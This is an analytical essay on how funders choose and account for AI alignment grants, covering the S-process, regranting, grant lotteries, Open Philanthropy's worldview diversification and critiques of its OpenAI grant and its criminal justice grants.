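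The S-process comes close to letting a single enthusiastic reviewer approve a grant. Suppose six reviewers judge each proposal independently, and any one of them can approve it. Each has a 20% chance of recognising an excellent but unusual project and a 5% chance of mistakenly liking a worthless one.

| Rule | Chance of funding the excellent project | Chance of funding a worthless one |
|---|---|---|
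| One approval is enough | 74% | 26% |
| Four of six must approve | 1.7% | 0.01% |
| Any reviewer can veto | 0.006% | almost zero |

If one proposal in 100 is excellent and the rest are worthless, the one-approval rule funds about 36 worthless projects for each excellent one. With grants of equal size, the funder comes out ahead only if an excellent project does more good than about 37 safe grants. The four-vote rule funds few projects, most of them excellent, but it misses 98% of the excellent proposals. A hits-based funder should therefore prefer single approvals if it believes that hits are very large. A funder whose worst projects could do real harm, beyond wasting money, has a reason to allow vetoes, because single approvals fund so many bad projects.

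Recommenders in the S-process can't approve everything they like, since each approval uses up part of their share. An enthusiast has to compare a project with her other favourites, which should keep out some of the worthless ones. No one can veto a grant, though. In the 2021 round, a recommender could at first keep a grant off the public list, although the money still went out. The recommenders unanimously gave up this power, partly because leaving a grant on the list would have looked like an endorsement.

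The fund also lets one person approve a grant alone, through what it calls speculation grants. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses trusted people who can give money before the round finishes. According to Mowshowitz, an applicant in 2024 needed at least $10,000 from these speculators to be sure of a place in the main round, and the speculators' choices greatly improved the average quality of what recommenders saw. He also explained that if the recommenders later value a grant highly, the fund refills the speculator's budget, sometimes with extra money.

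This is the fastest check on individual judgment in any of these methods, because it takes months instead of years. In the 2025 figures, seven organisations had received speculation grants that exceeded what the recommenders later thought justified, by a total of $0.59 million. The recommenders backed $6.15 million in speculation grants that the fund had already paid out. But the check measures agreement with the recommenders, who are busy and know which projects a speculator has already supported. A speculator who wants to keep her budget has reason to fund what they will probably like, which may discourage the unusual choices that needing only one person's approval makes possible.

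### Giving individuals their own budgets

In regranting, a funder gives an outside individual, called a regrantor, a sum of money to grant on his or her own judgment, without a group decision. Manifund has run such a programme for AI safety every year since 2023. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, an average of about $154,000 each. For 2026, Manifund proposed another round with 10 to 15 regrantors, who would start with $100,000 each and get more if their grants looked exciting. If it could raise $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others, for a total of $4 million, which leaves some money for increases.

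Manifund looks for regrantors with good taste, enough time and a supply of promising projects. Many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and it now wants such people to put in some of their own money. In 2023 Joel Becker, one of the first regrantors, met a need so small that a large foundation could easily have missed it. He paid Rob Long, a specialist in AI consciousness, $7,200 for five weeks of work. Long had a proposal that he was unsure whether to take to AI companies, and he would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs.

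Manifund's main argument is that many people's first $100,000 of grants "will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". The professional has already funded the best projects she knows of, while a newcomer can start with the best project among his own contacts.

Whether a regrantor's choice is better than a professional's last grant depends partly on how far down her list she has to go. Suppose she sees 100 proposals that cost $100,000 each and ranks them perfectly. A regrantor sees five others of the same average quality and funds his favourite, but his errors in judging them are as large as the real differences between projects. His choice will on average be 0.82 standard deviations better than a typical proposal. If the professional funds 50 of her 100, her last grant is about average, so his is much better. If she funds only 20, her last grant is about 0.86 standard deviations better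 than average, roughly equal to his. If his contacts' projects are on average one standard deviation worse than hers, his favourite is slightly below her average and worse than her last grant in both cases.

Manifund adds that regranting is easier to expand because foundations can't hire and train staff quickly. This fits Coefficient Giving's statement that it is limited more by staff time than by money. A grantmaker with too little time will also miss good projects, and a regrantor who finds one can be useful without having better judgment than the grantmaker.

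Regranting has several drawbacks. Manifund asks donors to add 5% for its operations. A part-time regrantor can't investigate much, and one who funds people he knows may overrate them. Applicants can also approach several regrantors. If each of 13 regrantors has a 5% chance of mistakenly funding a worthless project, and they judge independently, there is a 49% chance that at least one will fund it. Regrantors' limited budgets limit the money lost on any one mistake, but not the harm a dangerous project could do.

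Manifund publishes every regrant with its amount and the regrantor's name, so donors can follow one person's choices over several years. They can't do this with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published tables. Manifund's list leaves out projects that a regrantor considered and declined, and regrantors don't have to estimate the odds of success or the value of another dollar. Manifund argues that a single early grant has already justified the whole programme, but a list of grants can support that claim only if people agree on how to value a success.

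### A public fund with outside donors

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project takes a more conventional approach. Researchers apply for grants, typically of £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute vets the proposals. Projects can also get computing resources and expert guidance. The fund covers fields including cryptography, game theory, economics, cognitive science and computational complexity. Business Today reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was adding $7.5 million, which brought the fund's total to more than £27 million. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of that.

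OpenAI said its money doesn't influence the selection process and only allows the institute to support more of the projects it has vetted. This separation is valuable because an AI company that chose its own critics would have a conflict of interest. It also means that a donor in effect funds proposals that would otherwise have fallen just below the cut-off. The value of adding money therefore depends on those proposals, even if the best projects in the portfolio are much better.

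The institute judges complete proposals from researchers in many disciplines, which takes more expertise than checking whether an organisation is well run. Some of the people best able to judge the work have since left to found Resolution. If the institute keeps reviewers' scores for the proposals it turned down, it could compare those scores with what the researchers later published, though this would not separate the effect of the money from the reviewers' skill.

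### Drawing lots

A partial lottery can separate those two effects. Reviewers reject the weak proposals, and the funder draws lots among the rest. Because only chance decides who wins, any later systematic difference between winners and losers must come from the grant.

Using a lottery lowers the expected quality of the grants somewhat. Suppose a funder can support a fifth of its applicants, and its reviewers' average scores have a reliability of 0.5, at the low end of what Norwegian funders achieved. If it funds the highest-scoring proposals, its grants will be about 1.0 standard deviations better than the typical proposal, as judged by a large group of similar reviewers. If it rejects the lower half and chooses among the rest by lottery, they will be about 0.56 better. But scores predict later output much less well than they predict other reviewers' opinions. With the correlation of about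 0.19 that the NIH data imply across all applicants, the advantage in later citations is only 0.27 standard deviations for ranking and 0.15 for the lottery.

To learn from a grant lottery, a funder has to measure an outcome that is fairly common. Suppose 50% of winners are still doing alignment research three years later, compared with 30% of losers. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 93 winners and 93 losers. Major successes are too rare to use, since distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes about 435 of each. The Alignment Project might reach 93 of each if it made many small grants, but Resolution's $160 million went to one organisation, and a lottery cannot be used for funding like that.

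## Dividing a budget between worldviews

A funder that supports several causes has to decide how much to spend on alignment research before choosing alignment grants. Estimates of good per dollar can't settle this, because the answer depends on questions such as how much animals or future generations matter. Open Philanthropy responded with worldview diversification, giving a substantial budget to each of several plausible worldviews. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs about facts, values and method that favours one kind of giving.

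### Why one scale can't set the budget

In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) compared bed nets with campaigns that press companies to stop caging hens. GiveWell estimated that nets saved a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns spared about 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life was 25% better for two years, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at one cent each.

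That produces Karnofsky's 10,000-fold gap if a hen's year matters as much as a person's. If it matters a hundredth as much, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good per dollar, and if it doesn't matter at all, the campaigns do none. The two causes are equal only if a hen's year is worth about one ten-thousandth of a person's, and Karnofsky thought the true value was unlikely to fall in that narrow range. A funder that compares both causes on one scale will therefore give nearly all its money to one of them.

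Karnofsky (2018) explained in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* that averaging over the possible values doesn't help, because the result depends on the unit. Suppose a funder thinks a person is equally likely to count for 100 hens or for a million. Measured in people, a hen is worth about 1/200 of a person on average, so the campaigns do 50 times as much good as the nets. Measured in hens, a person is worth about 500,000 hens on average, so the nets do 50 times as much good as the campaigns. The funder's beliefs are the same in both calculations. Karnofsky found it more intuitive to measure in people, but he knew of no principle for choosing between the units.

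### The case for backing one worldview

Karnofsky began his 2016 essay with the case against his own policy. If giving based on one worldview would be 10,000 times as good as the alternatives if that worldview were right, even a 1% chance that it is right makes the giving 100 times as good in expectation. A funder that only wants the highest expected value doesn't mind the risk of doing no good, so it should apparently put its whole budget behind its best guess.

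Karnofsky accepted the goal but not the conclusion. He could imagine deciding, after more thought, that any of several worldviews was the best bet, partly because intelligent people who knew the arguments for each one still rejected it. He therefore treated the plausible worldviews as roughly similar in expected value, for much the same reasons he preferred cluster thinking. Someone who trusts the 10,000-fold estimate will think he assumed away the problem.

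### How far diminishing returns go

If the worldviews are roughly similar, diminishing returns are a reason to spread the money between them. Karnofsky guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a cause such as farm animal welfare or AI risk. He thought that beyond that, ten times the money would do only about twice the good.

He then imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If one standard budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview, putting ten budgets into the best worldview yields 2 × 5 = 10 units, while putting one budget into each worldview yields 5 + 9 = 14.

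If the best worldview is *k* times as good as the others, concentrating the budget on it yields 2*k* and spreading yields *k* + 9, so concentrating is better when *k* is greater than 9. Karnofsky acknowledged that his argument applied only to worldviews with reasonably similar expected value, and that a gap of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

A funder can also do better than either extreme by giving the best worldview more money than the others, but not all of it. If Karnofsky's rule held at every scale, the good a cause did would grow with roughly the 0.3 power of its budget. The funder would then do the most good by moving money between causes until the last dollar did as much good in each.

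| Advantage of the best worldview | Units if it gets everything | Units from an even split | Units from the ideal split | Its share in the ideal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 10 | 14 | 15.7 | 53% |
| 9 times | 18 | 18 | 22.6 | 72% |
| 20 times | 40 | 29 | 43.4 | 89% |
| 100 times | 200 | 109 | 201.7 | 99% |

In Karnofsky's example, the best worldview should get more than half the money. If its advantage is 100-fold, as it is for the hen campaigns if a hen counts for a hundredth of a person, the other nine worldviews together get about 1% of the money. So diminishing returns alone can't justify a substantial budget for a worldview that looks far worse than its rival.

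Karnofsky added the possibility of large mistakes. Suppose that one of the ten worldviews, and nobody knows which, would yield 1,000 units per budget, while another would yield nothing. Spreading the money is certain to fund the valuable one and yields at least 1,008 units, while concentrating on the favourite yields 208 on average. The favourite is now expected to yield 104 units per budget and each of the others about 101, so its fivefold advantage has almost disappeared. This depends on every worldview being equally likely to be the valuable one. People who care most about future generations could reply that an enormous payoff is much likelier under their worldview than under the others.

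### An agreement made in ignorance

Another of Karnofsky's arguments does not require a common scale. He imagined people with different values agreeing on how to use money before any of them knew who would have it, behind what philosophers call a veil of ignorance. Suppose there are ten of them and one will become very rich. Without an agreement, each has a one in ten chance of being rich and doing 2 units of good for a favourite cause, an expected 0.2 units. If they agree that the rich one will fund all ten causes, each cause is sure to get 1 unit. The rich person then does half as much good for their own cause, but before anyone knows who will be rich, each person can expect five times as much good for their cause.

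This agreement is hypothetical, so a rich donor who is confident in her values can ask why it should bind her. Karnofsky called reasoning from such an agreement a good heuristic rather than a proof. The agreement also covers only the worldviews someone chooses to include, and Karnofsky had in mind those his organisation found appealing.

Karnofsky also had practical reasons for dividing the budget. Open Philanthropy expected to change its mind about worldviews, perhaps within ten years, and wanted experienced staff in place if a different cause came to look best. Knowing more causes would also let it advise more donors. And it could learn more about its own judgment, because if it worked on ten unrelated causes and failed in all of them, that would be some evidence of a mistake. Karnofsky didn't think worldview diversification made sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly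 confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### The buckets of 2018

The 2016 essay didn't explain how to divide the money, but in January 2018 Open Philanthropy proposed splitting its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for grants. It had three main worldviews in mind. In the long-termist worldview, a grant's value depends on how much it improves civilisation's long-run prospects. The other two cover a shorter period, and one includes only people while the other also gives animals significant weight.

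Open Philanthropy argued that comparing all giving on one scale is circular. Many people prefer conventional charity because they distrust speculative calculations, and a funder that uses a speculative calculation to judge this distrust has already assumed it is mistaken.

Karnofsky also objected that a single scale could lead a funder to reject rare opportunities. In his example, a dollar spent on hen campaigns does as much good as improving five years of human life, while the best ordinary health charities need $500 to improve one year. A newly found treatment would improve two million human years for $1 million. A funder using one scale would turn it down because it is less than half as good as the hen campaigns, even though it is 1,000 times as good as the ordinary health charities. Karnofsky thought the intuitive case for funding it was strong.

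The size of each bucket would depend on several things, including how plausible staff found the worldview after long reflection and how much would be at stake if it were true. Suppose a funder is 80% confident in worldview A and 20% confident in worldview B, but B's opportunities would be 1,000 times as good if B were right. Dividing the budget by confidence gives B a fifth of the money, while maximising expected value gives it nearly all. Open Philanthropy expected to end up somewhere in between but had no rule for choosing the split.

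It also imagined representatives of the worldviews making deals. The long-termist and near-termist representatives might agree to give long-termist work more money if the risk of civilisation's permanent collapse turned out to be above some level, and less if it was below another. Open Philanthropy considered honouring deals that the representatives would have made before anyone had studied the risks. It thought the opportunities to reduce catastrophic risk were surprisingly good, so this reasoning favoured a larger long-termist share.

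Open Philanthropy planned to have interested staff write down their preferred allocations and discuss the differences, after which the funders of Good Ventures would decide. More than half of all capital would probably go to long-termist work. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky thought less than 1% would clearly be too little for this and more than 50% too much. Open Philanthropy also wanted to spend at least $50 million a year each on policy work and scientific research, partly to gain expertise. Specialist staff would choose the grants within each cause and compare them with the last dollar spent from the same bucket of capital.

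Berger's 2025 account in the Stanford Social Innovation Review keeps the central idea. The funder uses shared units within a portfolio area but divides the overall budget according to how much weight it puts on each worldview or value. He wrote that almost any exchange rate between animal and human suffering leads to an all-or-nothing allocation, and that he doesn't expect the funder to ever fully resolve these judgments. Coefficient Giving's argument for a single bar across its funds can therefore apply only to funds that share a unit.

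### Exchange rates that contradict each other

A fixed budget for each cause can leave every cause worse off than necessary. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, showed this by working out the relative values that a funder's choices imply. If a funder passes up 2 units of animal welfare to get 10 units of health, it values a unit of health at more than 0.2 units of animal welfare. If it also passes up 5 units of health to get 3 of animal welfare, it values a unit of health at less than 0.6. The next year's choices may imply a range that doesn't overlap with this one.

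For example, suppose the last $1 million buys 10 units of health or 3 of animal welfare this year, and 5 of health or 6 of animal welfare next year. The funder moves $1 million from animal welfare to health this year and moves it back next year. Health gains 10 units and then loses 5, while animal welfare loses 3 and then gains 6. Both causes gain overall, and the funder doesn't have to decide how much animal welfare matters relative to human health.

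The 2018 scheme partly answers this objection, because each bucket can save money for a better year. In the example, the health bucket could spend $1 million more this year and $1 million less next year, while the animal bucket did the opposite. This would produce the same gains as a transfer between causes. But Open Philanthropy also preferred stable annual budgets, which help specialists plan, and it gives up more of these gains the more stable the budgets are. Waiting also doesn't suit every cause. Alignment funders who expect dangerous systems within a few years may want to spend their later budgets early or borrow from someone else's.

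Savings and trades make the implied exchange rates consistent, but the rates may still be arbitrary. Sempere wrote that a negotiated rate depends on things like how stubborn each side is. He thought a funder would probably do better to ask itself how much it values each outcome, then divide its budget so that the last dollar does equal good in every cause. That works only if the funder has such values to discover, and a funder torn between moral views that share no unit does not.

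Sempere accepted that nobody could yet make the necessary estimates. He considered such estimates fairly advanced for global health, new for animal welfare and very rudimentary for speculative long-term causes. He thought developing better ones would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions. He worked for an institute that develops such estimates, and he admitted that he knew little about how Open Philanthropy worked internally.

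### The weights are also guesses

The weights given to worldviews are no better founded than the moral estimates they replace. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Open Philanthropy said a major priority was having a team to examine and document the debatable views behind its choice of causes, and to invite debate on them. In 2023 Oehlsen, who led its grants for global health and wellbeing, agreed that it hadn't shared much of its thinking on how it compared people with animals.

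A clear advantage of weights is that a wrong one does limited damage. If a funder gives a worldview 10% of its budget when it should have given 20%, it has misplaced a tenth of the budget. If it instead compares all grants on a single scale, changing a hen's value from 1/20,000 of a person's to 1/5,000 makes the campaigns twice as good as nets instead of half as good, and could move the whole budget. A funder that knows its moral estimates are poor therefore has a reason to prefer weights, which depend less on any one estimate.

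### Whether animals get too little

A funder can also choose weights that seem to conflict with its own beliefs. In *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin* (animal welfare and global health), Ariel Simnegar (2024) pointed out that Open Philanthropy gave global health six times as much as animal welfare. Simnegar had argued a year earlier that animal welfare should get most of the money split between the two areas. This criticism is hard to dismiss because Karnofsky himself wrote in 2018 that even a 10% chance that animals matter would probably justify spending a great deal on them relative to near-term help for people, if the funder used the scale he found more intuitive.

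Oehlsen had replied to the first version of the argument, in which Simnegar claimed that animal grants were about 1,000 times as cost-effective. Open Philanthropy calculated that this would make improving a hen's farm conditions for 0.85 years worth a year of human life. The funder estimated that the gap was within a factor of ten, which it considered within the margin of error. It had already funded many of the best campaigns, so it thought the next animal grant would do about a fifth as much good per dollar as the average in the analysis behind Simnegar's claim. It also gave animals lower moral weights and made different assumptions about how bad suffering is compared with how good pleasure is.

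Cutting a 1,000-fold gap to tenfold means dividing it by 100. The weaker opportunities explain a factor of five, so the funder's moral assumptions have to explain a further factor of at least 20. Oehlsen didn't want to publish those numbers because they were so uncertain, so outsiders couldn't check the most important part of her answer.

Even a gap of less than tenfold could support Simnegar's conclusion. Animal welfare had about a seventh of the two areas' combined budget. Raising its share to half would be worthwhile if the last dollar spent on animals currently did more than 2.4 times as much good as the last dollar spent on health. This assumes that animal grants follow Karnofsky's rule and that global health grants do the same good per dollar at any level of funding. Oehlsen didn't say which area came out ahead, so her reply doesn't show whether animal grants passed that threshold.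 Simnegar suspected animals were ahead. According to Simnegar, the researcher Carl Shulman wasn't persuaded by the research on moral weights but still favoured animal grants over the funder's other next-best grants because so few people fund animal welfare.

A commenter replied that separate buckets are meant to avoid such comparisons, since differences in worldview matter more than better data. He also doubted that past success would scale, because meat producers can pay to resist a growing campaign, while nobody lobbies against fighting malaria. Another commenter objected that any division of money compares the causes implicitly, so the funder might as well compare them openly. Separate buckets answer this objection well if the funder believes the causes have no shared unit. If it defends the split by saying that its estimates are close, it has accepted the comparison and should explain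 the estimates. Oehlsen gave both kinds of reason, and said the funder was unsure whether it should equalise returns across the two areas.

### Bargaining between moral theories

Some proposals replace the chosen weights with a procedure. In a "moral parliament", imaginary delegates represent each moral theory and negotiate over the money. A funder could also give each theory a budget in proportion to the funder's confidence in it and let the delegates trade or borrow. Sempere discusses a simpler proposal, following each theory in a share of decisions that matches one's confidence in it, and finds that it leads to the same inconsistent exchange rates as fixed budgets.

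Bargaining can divide a budget without a common unit of good, because each side compares results only with its own best case. Suppose one delegate represents alignment research, which follows Karnofsky's rule, and another represents cash transfers, which do good in proportion to the money spent. With an even split, alignment research does 81% of the good it could do with the whole budget, and cash transfers do 50%.

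One bargaining rule that Open Philanthropy mentioned minimises the largest concession any side makes, relative to that side's best case. It gives alignment 30% of the money, and each side then achieves about 70% of its best case. Another common rule maximises the product of the two results and gives alignment 23%. Both rules give less to the cause whose returns diminish faster, in this case alignment, so an alignment delegate would have a reason to understate how fast its returns diminish. The funder would still have to choose a rule, and the choice between these two would affect 7% of the budget.

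Open Philanthropy also considered adjusting for what others fund. If 99% of the world's philanthropy served one of two equally appealing worldviews, Open Philanthropy would have a reason to favour the other. This adjustment helps neglected causes such as alignment research, but helps them less as other funders start supporting them.

### What the division means for alignment

Under this scheme, alignment research is funded mainly because the funder gives a large weight to the long-termist worldview. A grant to study deceptive models has to beat other long-termist grants, including work on pandemics, but it doesn't have to beat malaria nets. The funder has to choose between informed enthusiasm and cost-effectiveness estimates only within that budget. This may be why the funder can hold health grants to a numerical bar while mostly ranking alignment grants against one another.

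The division also keeps bad estimates from moving money between alignment grants and bed nets, whether the estimate is that alignment grants do very little good or a million times as much as the nets. The drawback is that weak alignment grants face less competition, especially when the budget grows quickly. Coefficient Giving expects to commit nearly three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025. By Karnofsky's rule, that would do only about 37% more good, and each extra dollar would do about a fifth as much as the average dollar did before. But the rule was a guess from 2016, when the field was tiny, and it assumes that the opportunities stay the same. More capable AI systems and more trained researchers may have created many better ones.

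The separation between catastrophic-risk work and malaria nets isn't complete either. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that some work on catastrophic risks might qualify even under the worldview that counts only people and looks only at the near term. At Linch Zhang's tentative price for cutting existential risk, healthy years for people alive today would cost about $4 each, far less than Coefficient Giving is willing to pay through health grants. A funder couldn't reject this comparison for lack of a shared unit, because both figures count healthy years of human life. To justify keeping the budgets apart, it would have to doubt the estimate of how much risk the money removes.

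## Who can hold the funder to account

A funder that uses its own judgment both to divide its budget and to pick alignment grants is asking other people to trust it. Critics complain that outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the grants, that nobody can remove a funder who keeps making mistakes, and that the money goes to the funder's friends.

These complaints need different remedies. A foundation that published every internal memo could still answer only to its donors, and one with an elected board could still favour its directors' friends. Disclosure helps outsiders notice errors and favouritism, but only people with power over the money can act on them.

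### What Karnofsky promised

Karnofsky's 2016 essay answered complaints about the funder's reasoning and personal ties by pointing to internal safeguards against bias and public write-ups of each grant's main pros and cons, premises and process. He warned small donors that these write-ups, unlike GiveWell's, would not always give them enough reason to trust the funder.

Karnofsky had no comparable answer to the complaint that outsiders cannot remove a funder's decision-makers. In *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), he wrote that his organisation had designed its process to put major weight on the views of individual leaders and grantmakers. That makes it easier to identify whose judgment failed, but gives outsiders no way to replace that person.

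The main donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, can hold Coefficient Giving to account. Forbes India reports that Tuna chairs it and talks strategy with Berger every week, and that the couple gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has stopped supporting some organisations, and its advisers found new funders for some of them. Coefficient Giving's other donors are a second check because they can leave. They committed more than $200 million to its initiatives in 2025, much less than the couple gave.

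### What the OpenAI write-up told outsiders

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory. In return, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that OpenAI asked about money for safety research and the funder proposed a partnership in response. The funder expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

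The write-up meets much of the standard he had set. Its main premise is that advanced AI might arrive within 20 years, and that if it did, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. The funder acknowledges a past disagreement with OpenAI, which at its launch had stressed distributing AI widely. The funder thought this might reduce the danger or increase it. It also concedes that fully explaining why the grant was so large would be "prohibitively difficult", and promises informal yearly reviews and a more thorough one after three years.

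Open Philanthropy says much less about the case against the grant. Karnofsky had told staff to consider the worst plausible case. Since OpenAI was trying to advance the state of the art in AI, that case was that money and prestige from a safety-minded funder would speed up the development of dangerous systems. Open Philanthropy doesn't discuss this, and says that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial on its own. Readers can't tell whether staff considered the danger and dismissed it or overlooked it.

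At the end of the write-up, the funder discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Earlier in the document, the funder says that it relied "in large part" on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the two leading candidates for a partnership. The write-up doesn't say whether the two researchers gave an opinion, or whether anyone without such ties made the final decision.

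The disclosure was useful because hardly any outsiders would otherwise have known there was a problem to ask about, but it didn't give them enough information to judge how much the ties had mattered. OpenAI's staff had also reviewed the text before publication, which helps with accuracy but gives the funder a reason to soften criticism.

### What the critics said, and how the grant looks now

The best-known early critic was the blogger Hoffman (2017). In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, he argued that the main thing the funder gave OpenAI for the seat was its endorsement. OpenAI had around $1 billion behind it, he argued, so the $30 million grant was only 3% of its eventual endowment and couldn't be what it wanted. By his count, the grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He expected future donors to take it as a sign that people who cared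 about AI risk approved of OpenAI.

One reply to Hoffman was that the billion dollars had been pledged but not necessarily received. OpenAI's accounts support this. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, so the grant's $10 million a year would have covered almost a third of that year's costs. Hoffman was probably wrong to treat the money as nominal. But as he told his commenters, if the money mattered to OpenAI, the funder had helped to expand an organisation that he believed was increasing the risk.

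Hoffman gave two reasons for the claim in his title, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. If OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), OpenAI would push DeepMind to hurry and skimp on safety. If the research didn't lead there, it would still draw money, talent and attention away from groups working on alignment. In 2017 he considered the second outcome more likely, but the progress of AI since then has made the first look like the more serious worry. Commenters objected that Google and Facebook also had strong laboratories, and that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had done far more to start a race in Asia. Some also thought researchers would take safety more seriously if a leading laboratory worked on it.

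Open Philanthropy had named the questions it would ask when it reviewed the grant, so others can now ask them. One was whether OpenAI would still be among the few leading laboratories. It plainly is, and the funder deserves credit for seeing that early. Another was whether the two organisations' leaders would stay aligned on AI risk. The evidence on that is poor. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board, citing a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, later joined the board. In November 2023 she and other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and she lost her seat when he returned within days.

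The remaining question is whether the partnership changed what OpenAI did, and the whole case rested on this. According to one second-hand account, a member of the funder's staff said that it had led to good changes but that a confidentiality agreement prevented anyone from describing them. That may well be true, but outsiders can't use it to judge the partnership. A funder that buys influence inside a company should expect this problem, because the company will usually want its board's discussions kept private.

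Defenders of the grant say that OpenAI would have existed without it, by raising its next funding sooner or taking more from its first donors. They see the grant as a cheap way to put a safety advocate on the board of what became a leading company. Critics say that the board failed when it mattered and that the grant encouraged people worried about AI to work on making it more powerful. Others defend buying the seat but think the mistake was failing to keep the influence it gave.

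Karnofsky defended the OpenAI grant in a 2023 interview with Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world, and stressed that much of the grant's purpose was to gain a part in OpenAI's early decisions. He also said he expected nine out of ten of his projects to "fail embarrassingly", so a critic can never show much by pointing to one bad grant, however bad.

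### Friends in a small field

The ties disclosed in 2017 continued. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic with his sister, and Moskovitz invested in its $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India puts Moskovitz and Tuna's stake at about $500 million in mid-November 2025. They had moved it into a non-profit vehicle early that year, which Tuna said was partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither they nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI.

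Moving the shares means that the couple no longer stand to gain personally, but their philanthropic vehicle will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. None of this shows that anybody steered a grant to help a friend or an investment, though it does show why the complaint keeps coming back. Outsiders now have less to go on than Hoffman did, because the funder stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with grantees in August 2017.

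Recusal is the obvious alternative, but Christiano's later career shows its drawback. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. He will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the Center loses one of the field's most experienced people for much of its central work. Karnofsky wanted to avoid this kind of loss.

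A private funder could take a middle course by listening to advisers with ties, publicly disclosing which advice came from them, and leaving the decision to someone without ties. This would have been possible in 2017 because Tuna and Karnofsky shared responsibility for approving grants. It gets harder with fewer people making decisions.

### Criminal justice reform

Most critics of the OpenAI grant shared the funder's aims, but people who don't share those aims have criticised Open Philanthropy's programme to reduce imprisonment in the United States. The funder ended the programme in late 2021 and moved the work to a new organisation, Just Impact, with $50 million over three and a half years.

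Early in 2026, Fox News reported that Open Philanthropy had given $130 million for criminal justice reform, mainly to progressive groups. Some of these groups had called for cutting police budgets or abolishing cash bail. Curtis Schube of the Center to Advance Security in America accused the funder of quietly paying for "all kinds of radical projects" that make society less safe.

| Recipient | Amount | Share of $130 million |
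|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Safety and Justice | $11.75 million | 9.0% |
| JustLeadershipUSA | $4.44 million | 3.4% |
| Color of Change and affiliates | $3.26 million | 2.5% |
| Fair and Just Prosecution | $3.00 million | 2.3% |
| People's Action | $1.93 million | 1.5% |
| American Conservative Union | $0.61 million | 0.5% |
| National Bail Fund Network | $0.40 million | 0.3% |
| Free Migration Project | $0.02 million | under 0.1% |

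The eight recipients in the table received about a fifth of the money, so they aren't enough to judge the whole programme. Some of the statements Fox News quotes were also made years after the grants, including one by People's Action in January 2026. But a funder that attaches few conditions to its money can't easily disown what the recipients' leaders go on to do, because it chose those leaders and left the decisions to them.

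The funder's spokesperson said that the projects aimed to improve public safety, reduce government spending and keep families together. The spokesperson added that the funder had paid for the American Conservative Union's work on the subject, and that Congress had passed the First Step Act, a federal law on prisons and sentencing, with support from both parties while the programme was running. This careful claim about timing leaves open how much the grants contributed, and it doesn't explain why the funder stopped.

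Open Philanthropy's 2015 bar was roughly a 100-fold return, so the programme's $130 million had to produce about $13 billion in benefits. That equals 130,000 healthy years of life at the $100,000 the funder later assigned to each. If a year in prison is half as good as a healthy year outside, the programme had to prevent about 260,000 years of imprisonment. Today's bar is about twenty times higher, so meeting it would require preventing about 5.2 million.

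A campaign that helps to change the laws of a large country could conceivably reach the lower figure. The higher one equals more than two and a half years of freedom for every prisoner in the United States. A rising bar could therefore be a good reason to end a programme that seemed reasonable at the start. The calculation leaves out effects on families, taxes and crime, and crime is Schube's main objection. If each prevented year of imprisonment led to crimes that took half a healthy year from victims, that harm would cancel the benefit to prisoners, and no number of prevented years would reach either bar.

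### Why a foundation should have this freedom

Foundations don't answer to voters, as governments do, or to customers and investors, as companies do. The usual defence is that this freedom lets them try what governments and markets won't. Karnofsky made this case in 2016, arguing that philanthropists have less money than governments or investors but can back ideas that only a specialist would recognise as important, because they don't need to justify their work to a wide audience.

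On this view, a foundation justifies its freedom by funding work that others would not. American donors get tax relief on their gifts, so other taxpayers bear part of the cost, and it is hard to see what they get in return if someone else would have paid for the same work. McCormick's support for the contraceptive pill passes this test easily. The OpenAI grant is a mixed case. If OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, as the grant's defenders argue, the grant looks less harmful, but only the board seat can justify it. Early support for alignment research passes, since few others would pay for it. The argument becomes weaker for conventional alignment proposals as the British government and AI companies start to fund them, but it remains strong for research those companies would rather not see.

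The defence also requires failures to be informative. If nobody outside a foundation learns what it tried and how it went, governments and other donors can't adopt what worked, and the public gets much less from the experiment.

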